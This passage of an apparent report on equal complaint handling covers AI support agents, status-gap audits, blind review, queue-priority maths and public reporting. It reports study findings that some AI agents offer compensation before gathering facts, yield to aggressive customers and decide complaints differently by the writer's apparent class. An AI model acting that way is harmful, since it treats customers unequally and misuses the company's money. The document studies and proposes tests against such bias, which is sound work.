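The risks grow when a model can offer money or close a case. Ng and colleagues simulated 2,500 service failures at airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. One model played a customer who revealed the facts gradually, and seven others each played the company's agent.

The agents often offered compensation before they had gathered the details of the problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply in 92% of the conversations examined, when it had obtained about 19% of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 31%. Qwen3-32B also offered 40% more money overall than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although its complaint handling scored lower.

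The agents also tended to give in too easily to aggressive customers, while with passive ones they waited for information instead of asking for it. Ng and colleagues did not vary the customers' status, but their result suggests how a status gap could arise even if the agent doesn't know who the customers are. People who are used to getting their way may push harder, and an agent that responds to pressure would then pay them more.

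Written procedures raised the average score for how fairly the agent handled the complaint, on a five-point scale, from 3.45 to 3.92 for GPT-5 and from 3.50 to 3.90 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding examples of past cases to the procedures removed much of the gain.

A company may also have one AI agent review another's decision, and the agents' titles could affect the result. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of a small OpenAI model rate film reviews and then see each other's ratings. The copy described as a junior trainee moved toward its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the copy described as a senior expert and team leader. The titles had less effect when the two models differed in ability. An appeal agent told that a "senior specialist" refused the original request might agree too readily, so hiding the first agent's title is safer.

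### The closest test so far

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) comes closest to testing whether complaint agents treat users differently by status. Two models rewrote complaints about financial companies, originally sent to a US consumer agency, in 36 styles that combined different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. The models were told to keep every fact. Three AI systems, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Jev, then judged whether each complaint deserved no action, a correction without payment, or money. Jev gives a probability for each option instead of choosing one.

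Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-class writers got slightly more generous decisions, but in the main test of 1,000 complaints, the share who received money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from an earlier round, the largest gap was with GPT-4o mini, which granted money 0.84 percentage points more often for higher-class styles than for lower-class ones. If a company handled 100,000 complaints a year from lower-class writers, a gap of that size would deny money to 840 of them.

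Individual decisions were less stable than these averages suggest.

| System | Chance that two styles of one complaint get different decisions on money | Complaints for which the 36 styles do not all get the same decision on money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The averages hide much of this instability because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a new style changes 38 decisions in 1,000, with 21 favouring higher-class writers and 17 favouring lower-class ones, the gap is only 0.4 percentage points. Most of the instability had causes other than social group. For Jev, group differences that appeared in both sets of rewrites explained about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from which model rewrote the complaint and how it happened to word it.

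Two checks make the small gaps more credible. Priest changed facts that ought to matter, such as by adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money. These changes shifted decisions by 49 to 387 times the largest gap between styles, so the systems were not ignoring the text. Two other models also checked whether the rewrites had altered any important facts. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and the other 11.7%, and they often flagged different ones. Removing the flagged rewrites from a sample of 40 complaints made little difference to the results.

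Priest then had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, but two of Jev's gaps reversed direction, and individual decisions did not become clearly more stable. The rewritten complaints were also less emotional, which could hide signs of a customer's distress.

The study did not vary names or fame, so it can't show how a complaint agent would treat a celebrity. Models also generated the writing styles it tested, and may have exaggerated how different groups write.

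### Counting the decisions that change

A test of whether AI systems treat users differently by status could use a measure from another part of customer service. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that graded human support staff from 3,000 real transcripts. The study changed details that should not affect the grade, including whether the customer was a VIP, and counted how often a yes-or-no judgment changed. Judgments changed in 5.4% to 13.0% of comparisons, depending on the model. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little.

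For complaints, the investigator needs both this flip rate and the status gap:

Flip rate = decisions that change ÷ complaints tested

Status gap = (changes that favour the high-status sender − changes that favour the ordinary sender) ÷ complaints tested

Suppose a complaint agent decides 1,000 complaints twice, once for a warehouse worker and once for a television presenter.

| | Presenter's complaint granted | Presenter's complaint refused |
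|---|---|---|
| Worker's complaint granted | 290 | 10 |
| Worker's complaint refused | 40 | 660 |

The agent changed 50 decisions, so the flip rate is 5%. Of those changes, 40 favoured the presenter and 10 favoured the worker, which makes the status gap three percentage points. If status had no effect, the changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

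Deciding each complaint twice also greatly reduces the number of complaints needed. The investigator would need about 430 complaints, or 860 decisions, to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. If each complaint could have only one sender, as in an audit of human staff, she would need about 3,760 complaints in each group.

The test could proceed as follows:

1. Collect real complaints, remove details that identify the senders, and have people who don't know the planned identities decide what the correct result would be. Include plenty of doubtful cases, where status is most likely to matter.
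2. Write an ordinary and a high-status version of each complaint, changing only one cue. Rotate the names so that each appears equally often in both versions.
3. Put the cue where the real agent would see it, such as the signature or the customer record. Test a "VIP" label or a subscription plan separately from fame.
4. Run both versions through the company's complete system, with its instructions and tools, but in a copy that can't pay anyone or close an account.
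5. If the agent asks questions, give it the same facts in the same words for both senders.
6. Resend some complaints unchanged to measure how often decisions vary by themselves.
7. Change an important fact in some complaints, such as whether the customer has a receipt, to check that the agent responds to evidence.
8. Compare the decisions, the sums offered, referrals to a human and the number of questions the agent asks, and check which of the changed decisions were correct.

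The last step, like a blind re-review of staff decisions, shows whether the agent was too strict with the worker or too generous to the presenter.

An outsider can run a simpler version of the test on the underlying model, but the results may not match the real agent's because the outsider lacks the company's instructions and customer records. Inside the company, the test can go further than an audit of staff because it can use real celebrities' names without deceiving anyone or sending a message in their name. The model's response to a famous name also reflects what it has learned about that person, so the investigator should use many celebrities and compare them with invented names and with invented people in the same profession.

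The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the information in the customer record. The reversal between GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5 in Chile suggests that switching models could change which customers the agent favours.

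## Designing complaint handling that answers everyone equally

To close a status gap, a company has to change how a complaint reaches the employee who decides it. One way is to put all complaints in one queue, sort them by severity, and give each to a reviewer who can't see who sent it. The reviewer explains the decision, anyone who disagrees can ask for a second reviewer, and each stage has a deadline. No AI developer appears to have tested this whole design, so the evidence comes from social media companies and hospitals that have tried parts of it.

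### One intake for every route

Every complaint needs a case number and a time of arrival, whether it comes through a form, an AI support agent, a legal notice, a journalist or an employee's private messages. Waiting time should run from first contact, so if a customer complains to the AI agent on Monday and reaches a person on Friday, the record should show a four-day wait.

The intake form has to work for people locked out of their accounts and for people who never had one. Complainants should describe what happened, and the company should choose the department, because the choice of form can decide the outcome, as it did in the experiment with intimate images on X.

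Connecting the systems for email, billing, legal notices and social media takes time and money. Lawyers will still have to handle some cases because certain legal notices must contain particular information. Staff should link duplicate reports so they investigate each fault only once, but everyone who reported it should keep a case number and get an answer.

If a single intake uses an AI agent that answers first and can close cases, the agent's mistakes can block complaints from anyone who has no other way to reach the organization. The agent should therefore be able to sort complaints and suggest answers, but not close a case that the complainant says is unresolved.

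### Sorting by severity and evidence

Staff can then sort the queue by how much harm a delay would do. A developer could start with limits like these and adjust them to its workload:

| Level | Examples | A person reads it within | Decision within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger to life or to a child | A chatbot is helping someone plan a suicide | 1 hour | 1 day |
| 2. Serious harm that is continuing | Intimate images, a false accusation of a crime | 12 hours | 2 days |
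| 3. Lost access or money | A wrongful ban, a wrong charge | 2 days | 10 days |
| 4. Other faults | A wrong answer that has harmed nobody | 5 days | 30 days |

Within each level, the oldest complaint goes first. Good evidence lets staff confirm a fault quickly, but a complaint without evidence should keep its place in the queue, since experienced complainants are more likely to know what to attach. The form should ask everyone for the same screenshots and details, and staff should ask again if something is missing.

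Research in hospitals shows that staff do not always follow a rule like this. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care* (Sangal, Su and colleagues, 2023) examined about 315,000 visits to two US emergency departments. Staff were normally supposed to take the sickest patient first and, among equally sick patients, the one who had arrived first. In 28.8% of visits, they passed the patient over at least once for someone less sick, or for someone equally sick who had arrived later.

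Patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, experienced this 11% more often than privately insured patients, after adjusting for severity, crowding and other factors. Some decisions may have had medical reasons that the records don't show. Sangal and colleagues found no significant differences between social groups among the most severe cases. Staff may have less room for favouritism in an obvious emergency, but these cases made up only 3% of visits, so the study could have missed a small difference.

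A complaint team can count queue jumps by having its software record each time a reviewer opens a case while an older one of the same or higher severity is waiting. The software can also prompt the reviewer for a reason.

People will also learn which words bring a quick answer. Staff should therefore rate a complaint by its facts and ignore labels such as "urgent". If someone exaggerates, staff can move the complaint down a level but should not punish the sender, because frightened people often exaggerate.

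### What a fast lane costs everyone else

Putting some complaints first makes others wait, but the added wait can be surprisingly short. Suppose one reviewer can handle 100 complaints a day on average, and 90 arrive each day at random times. A queue still forms, because complaints sometimes arrive close together and some take longer than others. If the reviewer takes them in order of arrival, the average wait before she starts on a complaint is:

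Wait = R ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of her time spent on complaints, which is 90 ÷ 100, or 0.9. R is the average time a new complaint waits for her to finish her current case, counting zero if she is free. If handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones, R is 90 ÷ 100², or 0.009 days. The average wait is then R ÷ (1 − ρ), which is 0.009 ÷ 0.1 = 0.09 days, or 2.16 hours.

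Now suppose some complaints get priority, although the reviewer still finishes the case in hand before starting one of them. If ρ₁ is the share of her time that priority complaints take up, the formulas that Virtamo derives in *Priority queues* become:

Priority wait = R ÷ (1 − ρ₁)

Others' wait = R ÷ [(1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ)]

If 10% of complaints get priority, ρ₁ is 0.09. Priority complaints wait 0.009 ÷ 0.91 days, or about 14 minutes, and the others wait 0.009 ÷ (0.91 × 0.1) days, or 2.37 hours.

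| Complaints with priority | Their average wait | Everyone else's average wait | Added wait for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.16 hours | – |
| 10% | 14 minutes | 2.37 hours | 13 minutes |
| 30% | 18 minutes | 2.96 hours | 48 minutes |

The average over all complaints is 2.16 hours in every row. This is an example of Kleinrock's conservation law, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* summarises by saying that if one class of customers gets favourable treatment, "other classes must suffer". When 10% have priority, each of them saves almost two hours, but each of the others loses 13 minutes because the delay is spread over nine times as many people.

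This helps severity triage, because the most dangerous complaints can go first without delaying the rest much. It also means that putting a few celebrities first is unlikely to explain why an ordinary customer waits a month. Other features of special treatment may do more harm.

Reserving staff for prominent complainants makes everyone else wait longer. Suppose the company sets aside 15% of its reviewing capacity for the 10% of complaints that come from prominent people. The rest of the team can handle 85 complaints a day and receives 81, so the average wait for ordinary complainants rises from 2.16 hours to about 5.7 hours, while the reserved staff are idle 40% of the time. A priority lane in a shared queue avoids this waste because reviewers return to ordinary complaints whenever the lane is empty.

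Complaint handling can also be unequal in how much discretion the handler has. If prominent people's complaints go to someone who can make exceptions and everyone else's go to someone who can't, the results will differ even if the waits are identical.

Special treatment can also reduce the pressure to fix the main channel. Suppose complaints rise to 105 a day, five more than the reviewer can handle, and 10% have priority. The ordinary backlog then keeps growing by five complaints a day. Priority complaints still wait only about 16 minutes, so the customers whose anger would most worry executives would barely notice the problem.

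If the company instead raised its capacity from 100 to 110 complaints a day, with 90 arriving, the average wait without any priority would fall from 2.16 hours to 59 minutes. This would cut ordinary complainants' average wait by more than five times as much as abolishing the 10% fast lane would.

In hospitals, too, capacity and organisation may affect waiting times more than a patient's status does. *Individual Patient Sociodemographic Characteristics Are Associated With Waiting Time to Physician Assessment* (Malmer, Fällman and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.7 million visits to seven emergency departments in the Stockholm region. After adjustment for urgency, crowding and other factors, patients with less than 10 years of education waited 2% longer than those with more than 12. But patients at the slowest hospital waited more than three times as long as those at the fastest.

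Real complaint teams have many reviewers, and complaints arrive in bursts after a faulty update, so actual waits would differ from these figures. A company can run a simulation with its own arrival and handling times before deciding whom to prioritize.

### Hiding identity until a decision needs it

To make a review blind, the intake software stores the complainant's name, contact details, follower count, plan and spending separately from the complaint. The reviewer sees a case number, the disputed decision and the evidence. The case number has to stay the same across messages so the reviewer can see that one person has reported five threats from the same account.

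The software should also choose the reviewer's next case. In Stockholm, doctors chose their own patients, mainly by urgency and arrival time, and could see each patient's name, age and sex before choosing. Malmer and colleagues found that patients born outside the EU and the Nordic countries waited about five minutes (6%) longer than patients born in Sweden. Names may have contributed to this difference, but the study did not test hiding them. The case for blind review of complaints is therefore based more on reasoning than on trials.

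Sometimes a reviewer needs to know something about the person. For example, a threat may be more credible if its target is a journalist whom the same account has harassed before. The reviewer can then ask a specific question, such as "Does this person do security research?" Another employee checks the evidence and answers without revealing the person's name.

A few complaints make no sense without the name, such as one about a false statement a chatbot made about a particular person. The reviewer can first rate the complaint's severity with the name replaced by "a private person" or "a holder of public office", and record a provisional decision if possible. She then sees the name, checks the facts and makes the final decision. If she changes her mind, she has to write down which fact changed it.

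Those records make favouritism easier to detect. Suppose reviewers make provisional decisions on 100 complaints from prominent people and 100 from ordinary people before seeing the names. If they then see the names and change 15 refusals to approvals in the first group but only two in the second, a manager should read their explanations for the 15 changes.

Blind review requires someone to remove identifying details and answer questions, which slows down simple cases. It also works badly if the complaint is already in the news or the conversation reveals who the complainant is. A reviewer who recognises the complainant should mark the case as recognised and pass it to a colleague who may not. If everyone would recognise the complainant, two reviewers can decide separately.

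### Reviewers with equal authority

The first person who reviews a complaint should be able to apply every rule and exception and order the remedy. Otherwise, people with contacts will try to reach someone who can.

Giving more people this authority can make decisions worse. In its reply to the Oversight Board, Meta said it had kept decisions that depend on context within small teams because quality and consistency suffered when larger groups made them. But too little discretion also causes mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) warns that very detailed instructions can make reviewers miss signs of danger, while very loose ones can lead them to different results on the same facts.

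A company can improve consistency by having reviewers regularly judge the same cases without seeing one another's answers. If ten reviewers each judge 20 shared cases a week and spend ten minutes on each case, the exercise takes about 33 hours of their combined time per week. When they disagree, the company can clarify the rule or add an example. Without this check, giving reviewers wider authority could leave more room for favouritism.

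Some cases will still need a lawyer, a doctor or an engineer. Any reviewer should be able to refer a difficult case to these specialists. The specialists should also receive a few refused complaints, chosen at random, to show whether reviewers are failing to refer complaints that need a specialist.

### Reasons, a second reviewer and a deadline

The company's written reasons should state which rule it applied, what evidence it relied on, what part automation played and how to ask for another review. The Oversight Board adds that people should still be able to see the reasons after losing access to their accounts, and should learn whether a government asked for the ban.

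Writing reasons for each of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would take about 33,000 hours at five minutes each, roughly the work of 37 full-time employees. Software can reduce this time by drafting the reasons from the reviewer's findings. In the study of Reddit posts, explanations from automated accounts appeared to work about as well as those from people.

Detailed reasons could help spammers avoid detection, so a company may have to conceal how it detected a violation. It can usually still tell the user which message broke which rule. It should conceal the same details from everyone, or an employee could give a friend a fuller explanation and so a better chance on appeal.

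An appeal needs a fresh decision. The Oversight Board warns that appeals are ineffective if a company puts the same decision through "the same automated process". It recommends prioritizing human review of borderline cases, especially when a single violation can end an account. The Board set out principles in its first case on a disabled account and expects to make formal recommendations in later cases. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a further case on December 2.

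The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first decision, because knowing it could influence her. If the two disagree, a third can settle the case. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the first two will disagree in 18% of cases, so the company needs an average of 2.18 reviews per case to get the 2.8% error rate calculated earlier for a majority of three. To limit the cost, the company can reserve this process for people who appeal and a random sample of those who don't.

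A deadline matters only if missing it has consequences. When that happens, the case should go to a named manager, and the company should reduce the harm of further delay where it can do so safely. For example, it could let a banned user read and download her old conversations while she waits, or block a dangerous chatbot answer until someone has reviewed it. Meta's content-based queue shows the danger of a bad default, because posts that nobody reviewed in time came down even though most were probably acceptable.

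Deadlines also create bad incentives. Staff may rush to refuse difficult appeals, or pause the deadline by asking the complainant an unnecessary question. Virtamo notes that the average wait is lowest when the quickest jobs go first, so a team with a target for the average could meet it by answering password questions and leaving complicated harms until last. Separate time limits for each level of severity, along with checks on a random sample of refusals, make these tricks harder.

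Deadlines also require spare capacity. Meta promised the Oversight Board that it would set time limits for extra reviews and plan for surges that would otherwise make it miss those limits. An AI developer needs similar plans for the week after a faulty model update.

### Employees, journalists and viral posts

Companies should not simply ban informal complaints, because these complaints sometimes reveal a danger that the published channel has missed. In the year before Meta disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers in 2025, the account posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated her complaints twice.

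After the first escalation, Meta removed a post that insulted her. It identified the threats and disabled the account only after the second. The Oversight Board concluded that a user without connections to Meta employees would have had "no recourse". A strict ban on contacting employees might have left the threats online longer, but relying on these contacts leaves people who lack them in danger.

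The better approach is to let employees pass on complaints but not decide them. An employee who hears from a friend, a celebrity or a customer opens a case and records who asked, when, how they know each other and what they wanted. The complaint then joins the queue, ranked by severity, and keeps its original arrival time if the person had already used the form. In an emergency, the employee can act first and complete the record afterwards.

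A Canadian inquiry into queue-jumping in health care recommended similar rules. According to the Red Deer Advocate's *Inquiry finds queue jumping occurred in Alberta*, Justice John Vertes proposed protecting whistleblowers and requiring staff to report queue-jumping. He also said doctors should not give other medical professionals priority as a "professional courtesy" unless there is an emergency or another compelling reason.

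The Red Deer Advocate's *Inquiry confirms queue jumping* reports that Vertes found no basis for claims that queue-jumping was widespread or that politicians were moving people to the front. He found some cases of improper access and recommended, among other things, reducing waiting times. This fits the queue example, since people have less reason to seek a favour when the ordinary wait is short.

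Logging will fail if staff settle cases in private conversations, so someone should regularly compare the log with the list of restored accounts, refunds and corrections. It will also fail if the form is so long that employees stop passing on real emergencies. The log contains sensitive information about relationships and journalists' enquiries, so few people should have access to it.

Viral complaints should go through the same review as any other complaint. The communications team can reply publicly with a case number, but it should not promise a result or choose the reviewer. If hundreds of people reply that they have the same problem, the complaint may deserve higher priority because of the number affected. The company should then look for everyone with the problem, including people who have not posted about it.

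Whenever an informal complaint succeeds after a formal one has failed, the company should also find out why the formal one failed. It might have misread the report, rated it too low or never opened it. In the journalist's case, Meta could have re-examined a sample of other people's reports of threats to see whether it had missed those too.

### Repairing similar cases

A correction should also help people who suffered from the same mistake but did not complain. This requires recording the rule, the classifier or model version, and the evidence behind each decision. When a reviewer reverses a decision, the company should search for other decisions with the same cause.

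Suppose an AI company restores a programmer's account and finds that the same faulty rule led to bans on 2,000 other accounts. In a blind review of 100 of those bans, 60 turn out to be wrong, so about 1,200 of the 2,000 are probably mistaken. If the suspected violation was minor, the company could restore all the accounts and monitor them. If it involved building weapons or abusing children, staff should review every account, which would take about 330 hours at ten minutes each.

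Mass corrections can work quickly, as when OpenAI repaired accounts after its fault in June 2026 and Google automatically restored Antigravity accounts. Both followed a problem that affected many people at once. Similar cases are harder to find after a single complaint, because a narrow search will miss people harmed by a related rule, and a wide one may lead the company to restore accounts that deserved a ban.

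False statements and dangerous advice require a different search, in which the developer tests the model for similar failures. If a chatbot falsely says that someone committed a crime, the developer can ask it about several hundred other people, including private individuals who agree to take part. Blocking the complainant's name would leave the fault in place. If a chatbot encourages a delusion, staff can write similar conversations and test whether the current model responds safely. Staff don't have to read other users' private chats to run these tests, but the tests may miss the circumstances in which the fault occurs.

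The company should notify everyone whose case it corrects, including people who have stopped using the product. Someone who lost work because of a wrongful ban may need written confirmation that she did nothing wrong, and she may also be owed a refund.

### What to publish

A public report would let outsiders check whether the system works for ordinary complainants. It should include these figures at least twice a year:

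| Figure | How to calculate it | Trick this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Median and slowest 10%, from first contact to a human reading and to a decision, counting open cases | Reporting only closed cases or automatic replies |
| Human review | Share of complaints that a person read before the decision | Treating an AI agent's answer as a human review |
| Overturn rate | Reversals divided by appeals decided, with unread closures listed separately | Counting neglected appeals as refusals |
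| Accuracy | Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals in a blind re-review of random cases | Improving the overturn rate by changing how lenient reviewers are |
| Remedies | Share of complainants who received a restored account, payment or correction, and how long it took | Counting an apology as a remedy |
| Employee interventions | Number of requests, their source and their results | Settling prominent people's cases off the record |
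| Similar cases | Number found and repaired after each type of correction | Helping only the person who complained |

The company should break these figures down by severity, by route (such as web form, support agent, legal notice, public post or employee contact) and by account type (such as free, individual paid, business or non-customer). Account type shows how much a customer pays but not how famous she is, so an outside researcher could compare a sample of prominent complainants with everyone else once a year.

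With five routes, four account types and four levels of severity, a single table would have 80 groups, many of them tiny. Two tables, one by route and severity and the other by account type and severity, would be better because they have only 36 groups in total. The Oversight Board also wants data on disabled accounts by region and language, which could go in a third table.

Small groups create problems for both accuracy and privacy. If four prominent people appeal and three succeed, the success rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Readers might also guess who the four were. The company can combine data from several periods until the group is large enough, but it should still publish the total number of complaints and let an independent auditor see the individual cases.

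Hiding the small group's figures may not be enough. If a report lists 30 appeals in total and 26 from other groups, anyone can work out that the hidden number is four. The company would have to combine that group with another or leave out a second figure.

Companies can also make their results look better by changing definitions, for example by classifying a journalist's enquiry as an ordinary web complaint or rating slow cases as less severe. The auditor should check for this by reclassifying a random sample of cases. When a definition changes for a good reason, the company should publish the figures under both the old and new definitions for at least one reporting period.
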